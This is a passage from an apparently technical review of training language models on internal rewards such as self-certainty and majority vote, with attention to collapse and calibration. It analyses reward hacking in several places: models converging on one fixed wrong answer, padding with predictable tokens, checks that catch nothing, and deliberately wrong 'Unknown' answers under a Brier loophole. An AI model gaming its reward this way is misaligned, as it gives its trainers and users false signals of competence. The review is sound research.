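Training first moves the model from B to C because C receives a higher reward. Accuracy peaks at about 51.5 per cent. W receives a higher reward still, so training continues past the right answer. After the peak, self-certainty rises while accuracy falls.

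This failure differs from the one in the sharpening theorem, where a model settles on the answer it gave most often at the start. Here the model settles on an answer it gave one time in a hundred at the start. This can happen because self-certainty does not depend directly on how likely a response is, so a rare response earns a high reward if its text is predictable. The toy model shows that this failure is possible, but its numbers were chosen to produce it, so the result is not evidence of how often real models fail this way.

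### Which models last

He et al. found that the results of training on majority votes depended heavily on the starting model. By step 200, the votes of a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters almost never matched the answer key. Another Qwen model of the same size had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and its rewards agreed with the answer key more than 80 per cent of the time throughout. A Llama base model with 8 billion parameters failed by step 40, while a version with further supervised training improved at first and collapsed later.

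Both base models started with higher entropy than their trained counterparts. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that high entropy lets a model benefit from internal reward. From their comparison, He and colleagues conclude that entropy cannot predict which models will last through long training runs.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They tested internal reward on 1,024 training problems, after removing those that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts. This should have helped majority vote, which can do the most damage on questions the model never gets right. Even so, majority vote improved only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while but collapsed after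 about 500 updates. Self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting.

The same models differed greatly in how well they tolerated incorrect rewards from an external checker. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that the checker rewarded that mistake. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70 per cent of the answers replaced, while Llama's results got worse from 50 per cent. Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with false answers as with true ones, which suggests that it was memorising whatever the checker accepted.

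Rahman and colleagues trace this to faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written steps support its final answer, as judged by a second language model. During training on mathematics with true answers, far fewer of Llama's correct responses than of Qwen's had reasoning that led to the answer. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its failure.

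To test the idea, the researchers prepared copies of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. They trained some on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained copies on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. With majority-vote reward, only the copies trained on full reasoning improved substantially, and the one also trained on the mathematical text improved most. The extra text did not help a copy trained only on final solutions. The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

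This experiment is the best evidence that the starting model determines the outcome, because the researchers changed the starting model on purpose. It doesn't show that faithfulness is the reason, since full reasoning also contains almost four times as much text as the solutions alone and teaches a model to write at length and check its work.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measure collapse with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which the vote rewards agree with the answer key on less than 1 per cent of responses. A wrong response that loses the vote counts as agreement, because the vote and the answer key both give it 0. So agreement can fall below 1 per cent only when almost every response gives the winning answer and that answer is wrong. The measure therefore marks the end of a collapse, well after accuracy has started to fall.

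Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training on true answers. This is plausible, since a model whose most common answers are usually right should take longer to reach the point where its votes go wrong, and it also produces more correct responses for a verifier to reinforce. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven runs ended after 14 to 195 steps and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training would have.

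The evidence is weaker than "strong correlation" suggests. Three of the seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation could come largely from the difference between these two groups. The measure's definition also includes agreement with the answer key, although He and colleagues say it needs no answer key. A trainer without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the sudden jump in vote reward that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

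### Why 32 problems are safer than 512

Collapse also depends on how many different problems the model sees. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on votes for 600 steps, using between 32 and 16,384 problems. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. A run on the 40 problems of the AMC, a competition test, was also stable, which may be why methods that train on the test questions have looked dependable.

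A harsher experiment used 32 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers. Accuracy on two other competition tests still went up.

He and colleagues suggest that a small training set makes the model memorise isolated answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Measurements support this, since after 600 steps the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting probabilities as the one trained on 512.

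Another explanation is that GRPO makes no update from a group of identical answers. With 32 problems, the model soon gives the same answer every time to each one, the vote reward reaches 1, and almost nothing is left to train on. Most of these runs had no penalty that could keep changing the model. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep arriving, and the reward can push the model in a bad direction on each one. If this explanation is right, small sets are safe largely because training on them stops by itself. Counting the groups that still produce updates at each step would test this.

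This would also explain how a model can improve by training on 32 wrong answers. The gain would have to come from something other than the answers, such as a habit of finishing or of working in a particular style. Mao and colleagues' experiments, which replaced questions with random tokens, show that such gains can be large.

### Giving the same answer to win the vote

Shafayat and colleagues call the collapse in their run reward hacking, or reward exploitation, meaning that the learner raises its reward in a way its designers did not want. The model was rewarded for agreement, and giving one fixed answer to every question produces perfect agreement without solving any problems. Nothing in the random tokens before the answer suggests that the model had worked out anything better, so it had no accurate belief to hide from itself.

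The question is harder if the reasoning stays correct. Suppose a model trained on votes is asked again for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. All eight responses correctly work out 210 but give 0 as the final answer. All eight win the vote, and the correct working could persist because the vote counts only final answers.

Pinker's first condition for self-deception holds here, because the model has the accurate answer, 210, which it wrote a line earlier. His second condition does not hold, because no part of the system keeps 210 from the rest, and every later token can depend on it. The model also probably doesn't believe the sum is 0. If a teacher marked the majority answer as correct and the pupils agreed to write "0" every time, they would have stopped using the answer line to report what they had worked out, but they would not be deceiving themselves about arithmetic.

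A later task that depends on the sum, such as averaging the same 20 numbers, could settle the question. If the model answers 10.5, it has kept 210 and the training changed only what it puts on the answer line. If it answers 0, the training has damaged its arithmetic or taught it to output 0 for everything. Either result could be explained without self-deception.

### A check that finds nothing

Lu and colleagues give an example in which a model seems to ignore the evidence. They asked for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. A number's proper divisors are its divisors smaller than the number itself. Those of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220. The proper divisors of 220 add up to 284, so the answer is 284.

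After 20 updates on Intuitor's reward, a model solved this problem in 2,691 tokens. After 115 updates, the same model correctly worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but then listed the proper divisors of 284 as 1, 2, 4 and 71, leaving out 142. It offered to confirm the list, wrote that 2 × 142 = 284, and gave the same list again. It therefore got a sum of 78 instead of 220 and went on to check the divisors of 78, which add up to 90. This response ran to 3,641 tokens, and its average self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the earlier response.

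The contrary evidence appeared twice, yet the model became more confident. This is closer to self-deception than the answers of 0 are, because the model seems to be trying to solve the problem and the false list guides everything that follows. It also resembles the result of the study of human parietal cortex, in which the brain encoded contrary evidence that had little effect on the final estimate.

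A simpler explanation may be the reward itself. Lines such as 4 × 71 = 284 and 71 × 4 = 284 are easy to predict once the numbers have appeared, so they raise a response's average self-certainty whether or not they test anything. Training on that average can teach a model to write text that only looks like checking. Zhang and colleagues saw a different loss of checking when the token entropy reward made their models write "wait" and "check" less often, whereas here the checks remained but no longer caught mistakes.

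Self-deception would require the model to neglect its checks mainly on answers that its internal activity marked as wrong, and a single response cannot show that. Carelessness that training has rewarded is enough to explain this response. Small models also make such slips without any training on confidence. Lu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a collapse, and they sampled the response with some randomness. Comparing many responses to many problems before and after training would show whether checks catch fewer errors.

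### Why Intuitor looked stable

Zhao and colleagues reported that training was stable when the scorer changed along with the model. Other experiments that rewarded self-certainty had less happy endings:

| Experiment | Starting model | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B base | 58 | 54.4% rose to 61.2% on MATH500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B base | 60 | fell to 49.6% on MATH500 |
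| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B base | about 270 | slow decline, no collapse |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 115 | peak at step 30, zero by step 80 |
| Rahman and colleagues | several Qwen and Llama models | about 500 | collapse in every setting |

The number of updates explains part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used 128 problems per update and Lu and colleagues used 64, so Lu and colleagues' models got about twice as many updates from one pass through nearly the same problems. Rahman and colleagues' runs were longer still, training each model on the same 1,024 problems about 30 times.

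The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters too. Lu and colleagues used a peak rate three times that of He and colleagues, which may be why their model collapsed much sooner. But Rahman and colleagues used the same low rate as He and colleagues, and their models still collapsed. Zhao and colleagues had to lower the rate to keep the run stable when they moved to a larger model.

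The starting model could account for much of the rest. Zhao and colleagues' main models were base models that gained from learning to format their answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B already scored 68.5 per cent on MATH500 before Lu and colleagues trained it, so it had less to learn about formatting. Zhang and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain, because their experiment was so similar to Zhao and colleagues' apart from the prompt.

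A penalty for drifting from the reference model may also help. He and colleagues found that it did little for most internal rewards but prevented collapse with self-certainty, at least within one pass. The penalty failed for Lu and colleagues, who used the same strength, and for Rahman and colleagues, who used a weaker one. All three groups scored responses with the model as it changed during training, so a changing scorer is not enough to keep training stable.

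The fall is also missing from some published scores. Lu and colleagues' main comparison reports Intuitor's scores from the point in each run where validation accuracy was highest. Measured at those points, Intuitor appears to raise Qwen3-1.7B's average over 12 tests from 39.2 to 43.5 per cent. Finding those points requires an answer key, which internal reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and within that range larger models did not reliably last longer. In He and colleagues' experiments with majority vote, Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a Llama-based mathematics model with 3 billion parameters outlasted its 8-billion version by about 40 steps. Those are only two pairs of models, though, and none of these experiments tested a much larger model, which might last longer if its most common answers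 were right more often.

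## Measured overconfidence after training with verifiers and with internal reward

In the training runs that collapsed, internal reward left models more certain and less accurate. To judge whether internal reward causes overconfidence, we also need to know how confident models become when they train on true answers. Several research groups have measured this and mostly found overconfidence there too, though its measured size depends on what they counted as confidence.

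### Probabilities, percentages and agreement

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence in a language model: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the percentage it states when asked, and the agreement among its sampled responses.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely for a single answer. Suppose a model reasons about a history question and answers "1848". The tokens of that answer might have a probability of 98 per cent, because the model settled on the date several sentences earlier. The model might write 70 per cent when asked how sure it is. If a researcher samples ten new responses, perhaps only four will give 1848.

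Self-certainty and low-entropy rewards act directly on token probabilities, and majority-vote reward acts on agreement among sampled answers. None of them acts directly on the percentage a model states, the kind of confidence users are most likely to see.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

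calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95 per cent and 39 of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 55 per cent and 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

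The error shrinks when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence stays the same. A model can also have a low error when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so researchers often add a ranking score called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

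The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a minus sign in front, it can serve as a reward. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time on some kind of question and states a confidence of q. Its average Brier reward is

−[0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²]

| Stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average Brier reward | Sum of the two |
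|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so it does not favour 30 per cent over 100. The Brier reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

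### Models trained on true answers

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two passages, which the researchers hid among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. One copy of the model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, and another on the sum in the last column above. The researchers then asked each model for its answers and its confidence:

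| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | right or wrong, plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | none | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests | right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
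| Six other tests | right or wrong, plus Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Isha Puri, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this only for the six tests outside the training task, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, the training task, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

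Both changes make sense if the model became more confident in all its answers. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the untrained model's average confidence was about 93 per cent on both HotpotQA and the other tests, and the trained model's was almost 100 per cent on both. Training on HotpotQA raised accuracy on that test by 23 points, more than the rise in confidence, but raised accuracy on the other tests by less than one point. The ranking score of 0.50 also fits a model that gives nearly the same percentage every time.

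Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and found that overconfidence rose even though accuracy improved. On the 2024 AIME, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The calibration error, calculated using only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Their explanation is that the best policy under a right-or-wrong reward puts all its probability on one correct response. This overstates what their proof shows, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward. But the reward does move probability away from wrong responses, and it gives a model nothing for remaining uncertain. Ma and colleagues suggest that the certainty then carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

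Some of the overconfidence is present before reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model they tested on two years of AMC problems, but *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes base models as well calibrated and attributes confident wrong answers to GRPO and similar methods. The findings may differ because they concern different kinds of confidence, since a model's token probabilities could be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not.

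### Overconfidence from the training rule

The optimiser can add overconfidence that the reward does not encourage. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict partly random events, such as whether disabling a gene will have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. Qwen3-4B ended with a calibration error of 0.292 under standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division by the spread. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67 and 68 per cent.

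A group of two responses shows why. Suppose an event happens 80 per cent of the time, and one response predicts it with a probability of 80 per cent and the other with 90 per cent. The 90 per cent prediction earns 0.12 more than the other if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't. Since 0.8 × 0.12 is smaller than 0.2 × 0.69, the accurate prediction earns more on average. But dividing by the spread gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap. The 90 per cent prediction then gets +1 eight times in ten and −1 twice, so training favours it.

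In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest or lowest value available. This bias arises only when the stated probability affects the reward, so it cannot explain the overconfidence in the MIT experiment, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. But it is a reason to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards when adding a reward for calibration.

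### Adding a reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues call their combined reward Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence as a percentage. If the model is right with probability p and states that probability, the combined reward averages p². This average rises with p, so the reward does not favor giving up accuracy for calibration.

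RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy within a percentage point of ordinary training. In a similar experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7 per cent, against 72.9 with ordinary training. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

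The improvement is less impressive as a sign of self-knowledge. A model that was right 62 per cent of the time and stated 62 per cent confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Most of the gain over the ordinary model's 0.37 could have come from learning a sensible average level of confidence. RLCR's ranking score of 0.69 shows that it did learn something about individual questions.

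Other researchers found that calibration rewards reduced accuracy. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight of the Brier reward and found that better calibration generally came with lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME compared with ordinary GRPO. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as goals in an overconfident model, because making right responses more likely tends to raise confidence, while a calibration reward is meant to lower it.

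To fix this, they apply the accuracy reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the tokens that give the confidence. They also compare the stated confidence with the accuracy of the whole group of responses, so if two of eight are right, the target confidence for all eight is about 25 per cent. On five mathematics tests, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128.

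### What the percentage leaves out

A model's stated confidence can leave out information that the model has. In the MIT experiment, the model trained on right-or-wrong reward stated percentages that ranked its HotpotQA answers no better than chance, but the probabilities it gave to the tokens of those answers had a ranking score of 0.72. On mathematics, the token probabilities scored only 0.52.

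The HotpotQA result meets part of Pinker's test for self-deception, since the model's stated confidence is near certainty while its own probabilities help to identify its mistakes. But its training did not reward it for using that information in its stated confidence, so we need not suppose that one part of the model was hiding the information from another.

Training can also reverse what token probabilities indicate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act in text versions of household tasks, games and online shopping. At each step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and part of its reward depended on whether the attempt succeeded. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than the stated confidence did. During training on recorded attempts, average entropy fell about sixfold,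 and low entropy became a sign of failure in two of the three environments. Its ranking scores there were 0.40 and 0.43, compared with 0.72 and 0.85 for the stated confidence. Rewarding low entropy in those two environments would have tended to favour failed attempts.

In two environments, the position of the step and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the stated confidence did. Hathidara also trained the model on live household tasks, where its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and its success rate did not fall.

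### When a wrong answer pays

A calibration reward can go wrong even if it compares the model's confidence with true results. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) studies rewards that favour wrong answers given with low confidence, such as the Brier reward used alone. Under that reward, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time can average at most −0.21 by trying to answer, but it gets 0 if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states a confidence of 0.

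Adding 1 for a right answer removes this problem, because p² is never negative. Doubling the weight of the Brier part brings it back. The best average reward is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever the model is right less than half the time. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on three small models. The table compares them for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the relevant passages:

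| Reward | Best average reward at 30% accuracy | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, plus double Brier | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

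With the double Brier reward, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Some responses read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. This low confidence was accurate because the model no longer attempted an answer, so measuring calibration alone would have made the training look successful.

Training did not always lead the models to exploit this loophole. On Big-Math, the double Brier reward left accuracy on hard problems at 32 per cent, about the same as ordinary training, although wrong answers would have earned more reward. On another mathematics collection, the same reward reduced accuracy almost to zero. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed.

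They also designed rewards without this loophole, some penalising overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence and others doing the reverse. The models mostly erred in the intended direction. Among the rewards without the loophole, the plain right-or-wrong reward left models the most overconfident.

### Better calibration from the model's own confidence

All the rewards for calibration so far need an answer key. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, report that rewarding a model for its own confidence can improve its calibration without an answer key. They cite the scratch-card experiment by Ptasczynski and colleagues as evidence that people use confidence as a reward when nobody corrects them.

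Their method, called RLSF, makes a model write ten answers to each question, each starting with a different first token. It scores each answer by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. A separate reward model learns to reproduce the ranking that these scores give, and the original model then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward is therefore based on the model's confidence before this training and does not track how its confidence changes during it.

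| Model | Test | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 54.5%, 61.1% | 0.251, 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 | ARC Easy (multiple choice) | 97.0%, 97.0% | 0.161, 0.051 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MultiArith (arithmetic) | 79.4%, 78.1% | 0.208, 0.184 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 53.7%, 58.6% | 0.429, 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 98.1%, 98.8% | 0.074, 0.078 |
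| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 85.6%, 88.1% | 0.122, 0.125 |

Van Niekerk and colleagues say that calibration improved on every task, but the table shows small increases in error for Gemma on both arithmetic tests. The errors are for token probabilities, not stated percentages. Training directly on the rankings, without a reward model, made calibration worse on both multiple-choice tests.

The largest improvement, on ARC Easy, probably came from correcting underconfidence. The untrained model was right on 97 per cent of the questions, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.161. Its probabilities must mostly have been too low, and a reward for confidence could improve calibration by raising them. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its calibration error fell by 5.5 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence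 rose slightly, and calibration improved because accuracy rose more. Neither result shows that rewarding confidence makes an overconfident model less confident.

Models trained with RLSF were better calibrated on all four arithmetic comparisons than models trained with a reward model that had learned from preferences between answers. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not compare RLSF with training on an answer checker.

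### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to state its confidence as a percentage after each sentence of its answer. Their method, RLMF, counts the percentage as faithful if it is close to how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers again. The reward also depends on correctness, ordinary calibration and format, so the method still needs an answer key.

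The new part is a reward for self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its percentages will turn out to be faithful, and the trainer calculates

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the actual share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 gives a Z of 0.99, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.51. When a response is more faithful than its group's average, the trainer multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. The multiplier is 1.99 for the first prediction and 1.51 for the second, so training more strongly reinforces the response with the better self-assessment.

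Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after training without the self-assessment multiplier, and 0.83 after the same training with it. Its accuracy in these three cases was 55, 59 and 57 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.77 without the multiplier and to 0.84 with it.

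Faithfulness is different from calibration, however. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and states 100 per cent confidence is perfectly faithful, even if it has collapsed into answering "0" to everything. The Brier score for agreement, which compares agreement with accuracy, improved from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen with the multiplier, but worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their signal avoids the decline that other internal rewards produce in long runs. Their experiments can't establish this, because the marks for correctness could have prevented a decline by themselves.

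### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on internal reward and another on true answers, then measure the calibration of both. Published results of this kind are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues compared only how well self-certainty ranked answers after the two kinds of training. In the closest result, Wilson and colleagues found that their model's agreement with itself exceeded its accuracy by more after training on votes than after training with a verifier. The comparison covers only agreement, in one model, over 26 updates.

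A fuller test would measure accuracy and all three kinds of confidence on new questions at several points in training. Stated confidence might differ little at first between training with verifiers and training with internal reward, because the MIT model trained on true answers already stated nearly 100 per cent, which internal reward could hardly raise. Any difference in calibration error would then come from accuracy. If a model kept stating nearly 100 per cent while its accuracy fell to zero, its calibration error would approach 1, compared with 0.37 for the MIT model on HotpotQA.

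## Training schemes that add a second check or reward novelty

Training on internal reward goes wrong when a model can raise its reward without getting more answers right. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by adding a second signal that is harder to raise in the same way. Some compute another signal from the model's own probabilities, while others use a separate model as a judge or choose tasks whose answers are easy to check. Signals that depend more on the model being trained can drift more as that model changes.

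### Voting across levels of certainty

Lu and colleagues traced the collapse of Intuitor to averaging self-certainty over a whole response. Their method, SIF (selective internal feedback), instead compares responses in pairs. The trainer samples eight responses to a question and ranks the tokens in each from most to least certain. It then averages self-certainty within ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others (six of the seven), and 0 otherwise. At most three of the eight responses can get a reward of 1.

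Suppose response A leads response B by 20 points in each of the two most certain windows and trails by 1 point in each of the other eight. A's average is about 3 points higher, so Intuitor would rank A higher. SIF would rank B higher because B leads in eight of the ten windows. SIF also ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips any question on which all the rewards are equal.

SIF's gains lasted longer than Intuitor's. Between the middle and the end of a 115-update run on Qwen3-1.7B, the share of sampled responses that were correct fell from 68.6 to 24.6 per cent with Intuitor and from 75.2 to 71.1 per cent with SIF.

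Lu and colleagues also tested the rule without the windows. After 40 updates on test questions, average accuracy on five tests was 46.8 per cent without the windows and 47.2 with them, but the test was too short for this small difference to be informative. Without windows, the rule rewards the two responses in eight with the highest average self-certainty, and accuracy under that same top-two reward fell to 6.14 per cent after 115 updates on MATH. The longer runs are better evidence that the windows help, although SIF also leaves out short responses and the top-two reward does not. In another comparison, leaving out short responses under Intuitor's reward raised final accuracy only from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent, while SIF reached 72.7.

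The windows don't remove the incentive to pad a response. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens gains 1,000 more that are at least as predictable as any of the originals. Because the windows spread over the whole ranking, the padding fills the upper ones and leaves most of the lower ones with tokens of higher certainty than before. The padded version beats the original by winning at least eight windows and tying the last. Responses did become somewhat more repetitive. On average, the most frequent word made up 9.35 per cent of a response at SIF's best checkpoint and 10.05 per cent at its last, while for Intuitor the share rose from 9.07 to 11.53 per cent.

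### Rewarding responses that would change the model least

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, propose a different score, which they call Vigor. For each response, the trainer calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. This list of changes is the gradient, and its length is short when the response already suits the model. Vigor rewards short gradients:

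score = −√T × (length of the gradient)

The factor √T, where T is the number of tokens, corrects for gradients shrinking as responses grow, which happens because the changes from different tokens partly cancel. In Wen and colleagues' measurements, the average gradient length was about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by √T gives about 2,850 in both cases. Without this correction, the model learned to write much longer responses and its accuracy collapsed. The trainer then ranks the eight responses to a question and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

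Vigor is more like a confidence reward than it seems. If the model chooses between two tokens and picks one it gave a probability of 99 per cent, the gradient with respect to the two tokens' scores has a length of 0.014, compared with 0.71 at 50 per cent. The full gradient also depends on the rest of the network, but confident text will generally have a smaller gradient and so earn more.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Vigor averaged 69.8 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 66.5 for Intuitor and 67.1 for training on true answers. Most of its lead over Intuitor came from one test, the AMC. Lu and colleagues later ran Vigor beside their own method on three smaller models, with less favourable results. These are average scores on 12 mathematics and science tests, in per cent:

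| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Gradient length (Vigor) | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, end of training | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The SIF scores come from the end of each run and the others from the point where validation accuracy was highest, so the comparison favours the other methods. SIF still beat training on true answers on both Qwen models. A reward with no information about correctness should not beat true answers by teaching mathematics alone, so some of the gain probably came from response length or style. On Llama, SIF gained only 1.5 points and majority vote did better. Lu and colleagues trained on one small dataset, and their largest model has 3 billion parameters.

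### Two internal rewards at once

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines self-certainty and agreement because they fail in different ways. The agreement reward is the share of the group's readable answers that match the response's own answer. The trainer rescales each reward separately within the group, as GRPO does, and averages the two results. The separate rescaling matters because agreement runs from 0 to 1, while self-certainty has a much larger scale. When the researchers added the raw rewards, self-certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on the update as agreement.

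If a padded response scores 1.5 on self-certainty after this rescaling but −1.5 on agreement because no other response shares its answer, its advantage is 0. Padding is therefore rewarded only when the answer is also common among the responses.

They also penalise some tokens for moving away from their previous probabilities. For each token, the trainer multiplies how far its log probability lies above the average by how far its advantage does. This product is the token's contribution to the covariance in the formula for falling entropy, and the penalty applies to the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest products.

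Joarder and colleagues trained for 340 updates, nearly six passes through MATH. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the versions with a single internal reward ended at 0 per cent on GSM8K, while the full method, which combines two internal rewards with a penalty on tokens, kept about 89 per cent of its peak score. Without the penalty, training with both rewards broke down at around update 240. So the second reward delayed the failure, and the penalty delayed it further. Longer training could still fail, because a model that wrote the same short template and the answer "0" for every question would score well on both rewards.

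### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check by rewriting each question with the same mathematical content. The trainer samples a group of responses to each version, and the majority answer to each version serves as the answer key for the other.

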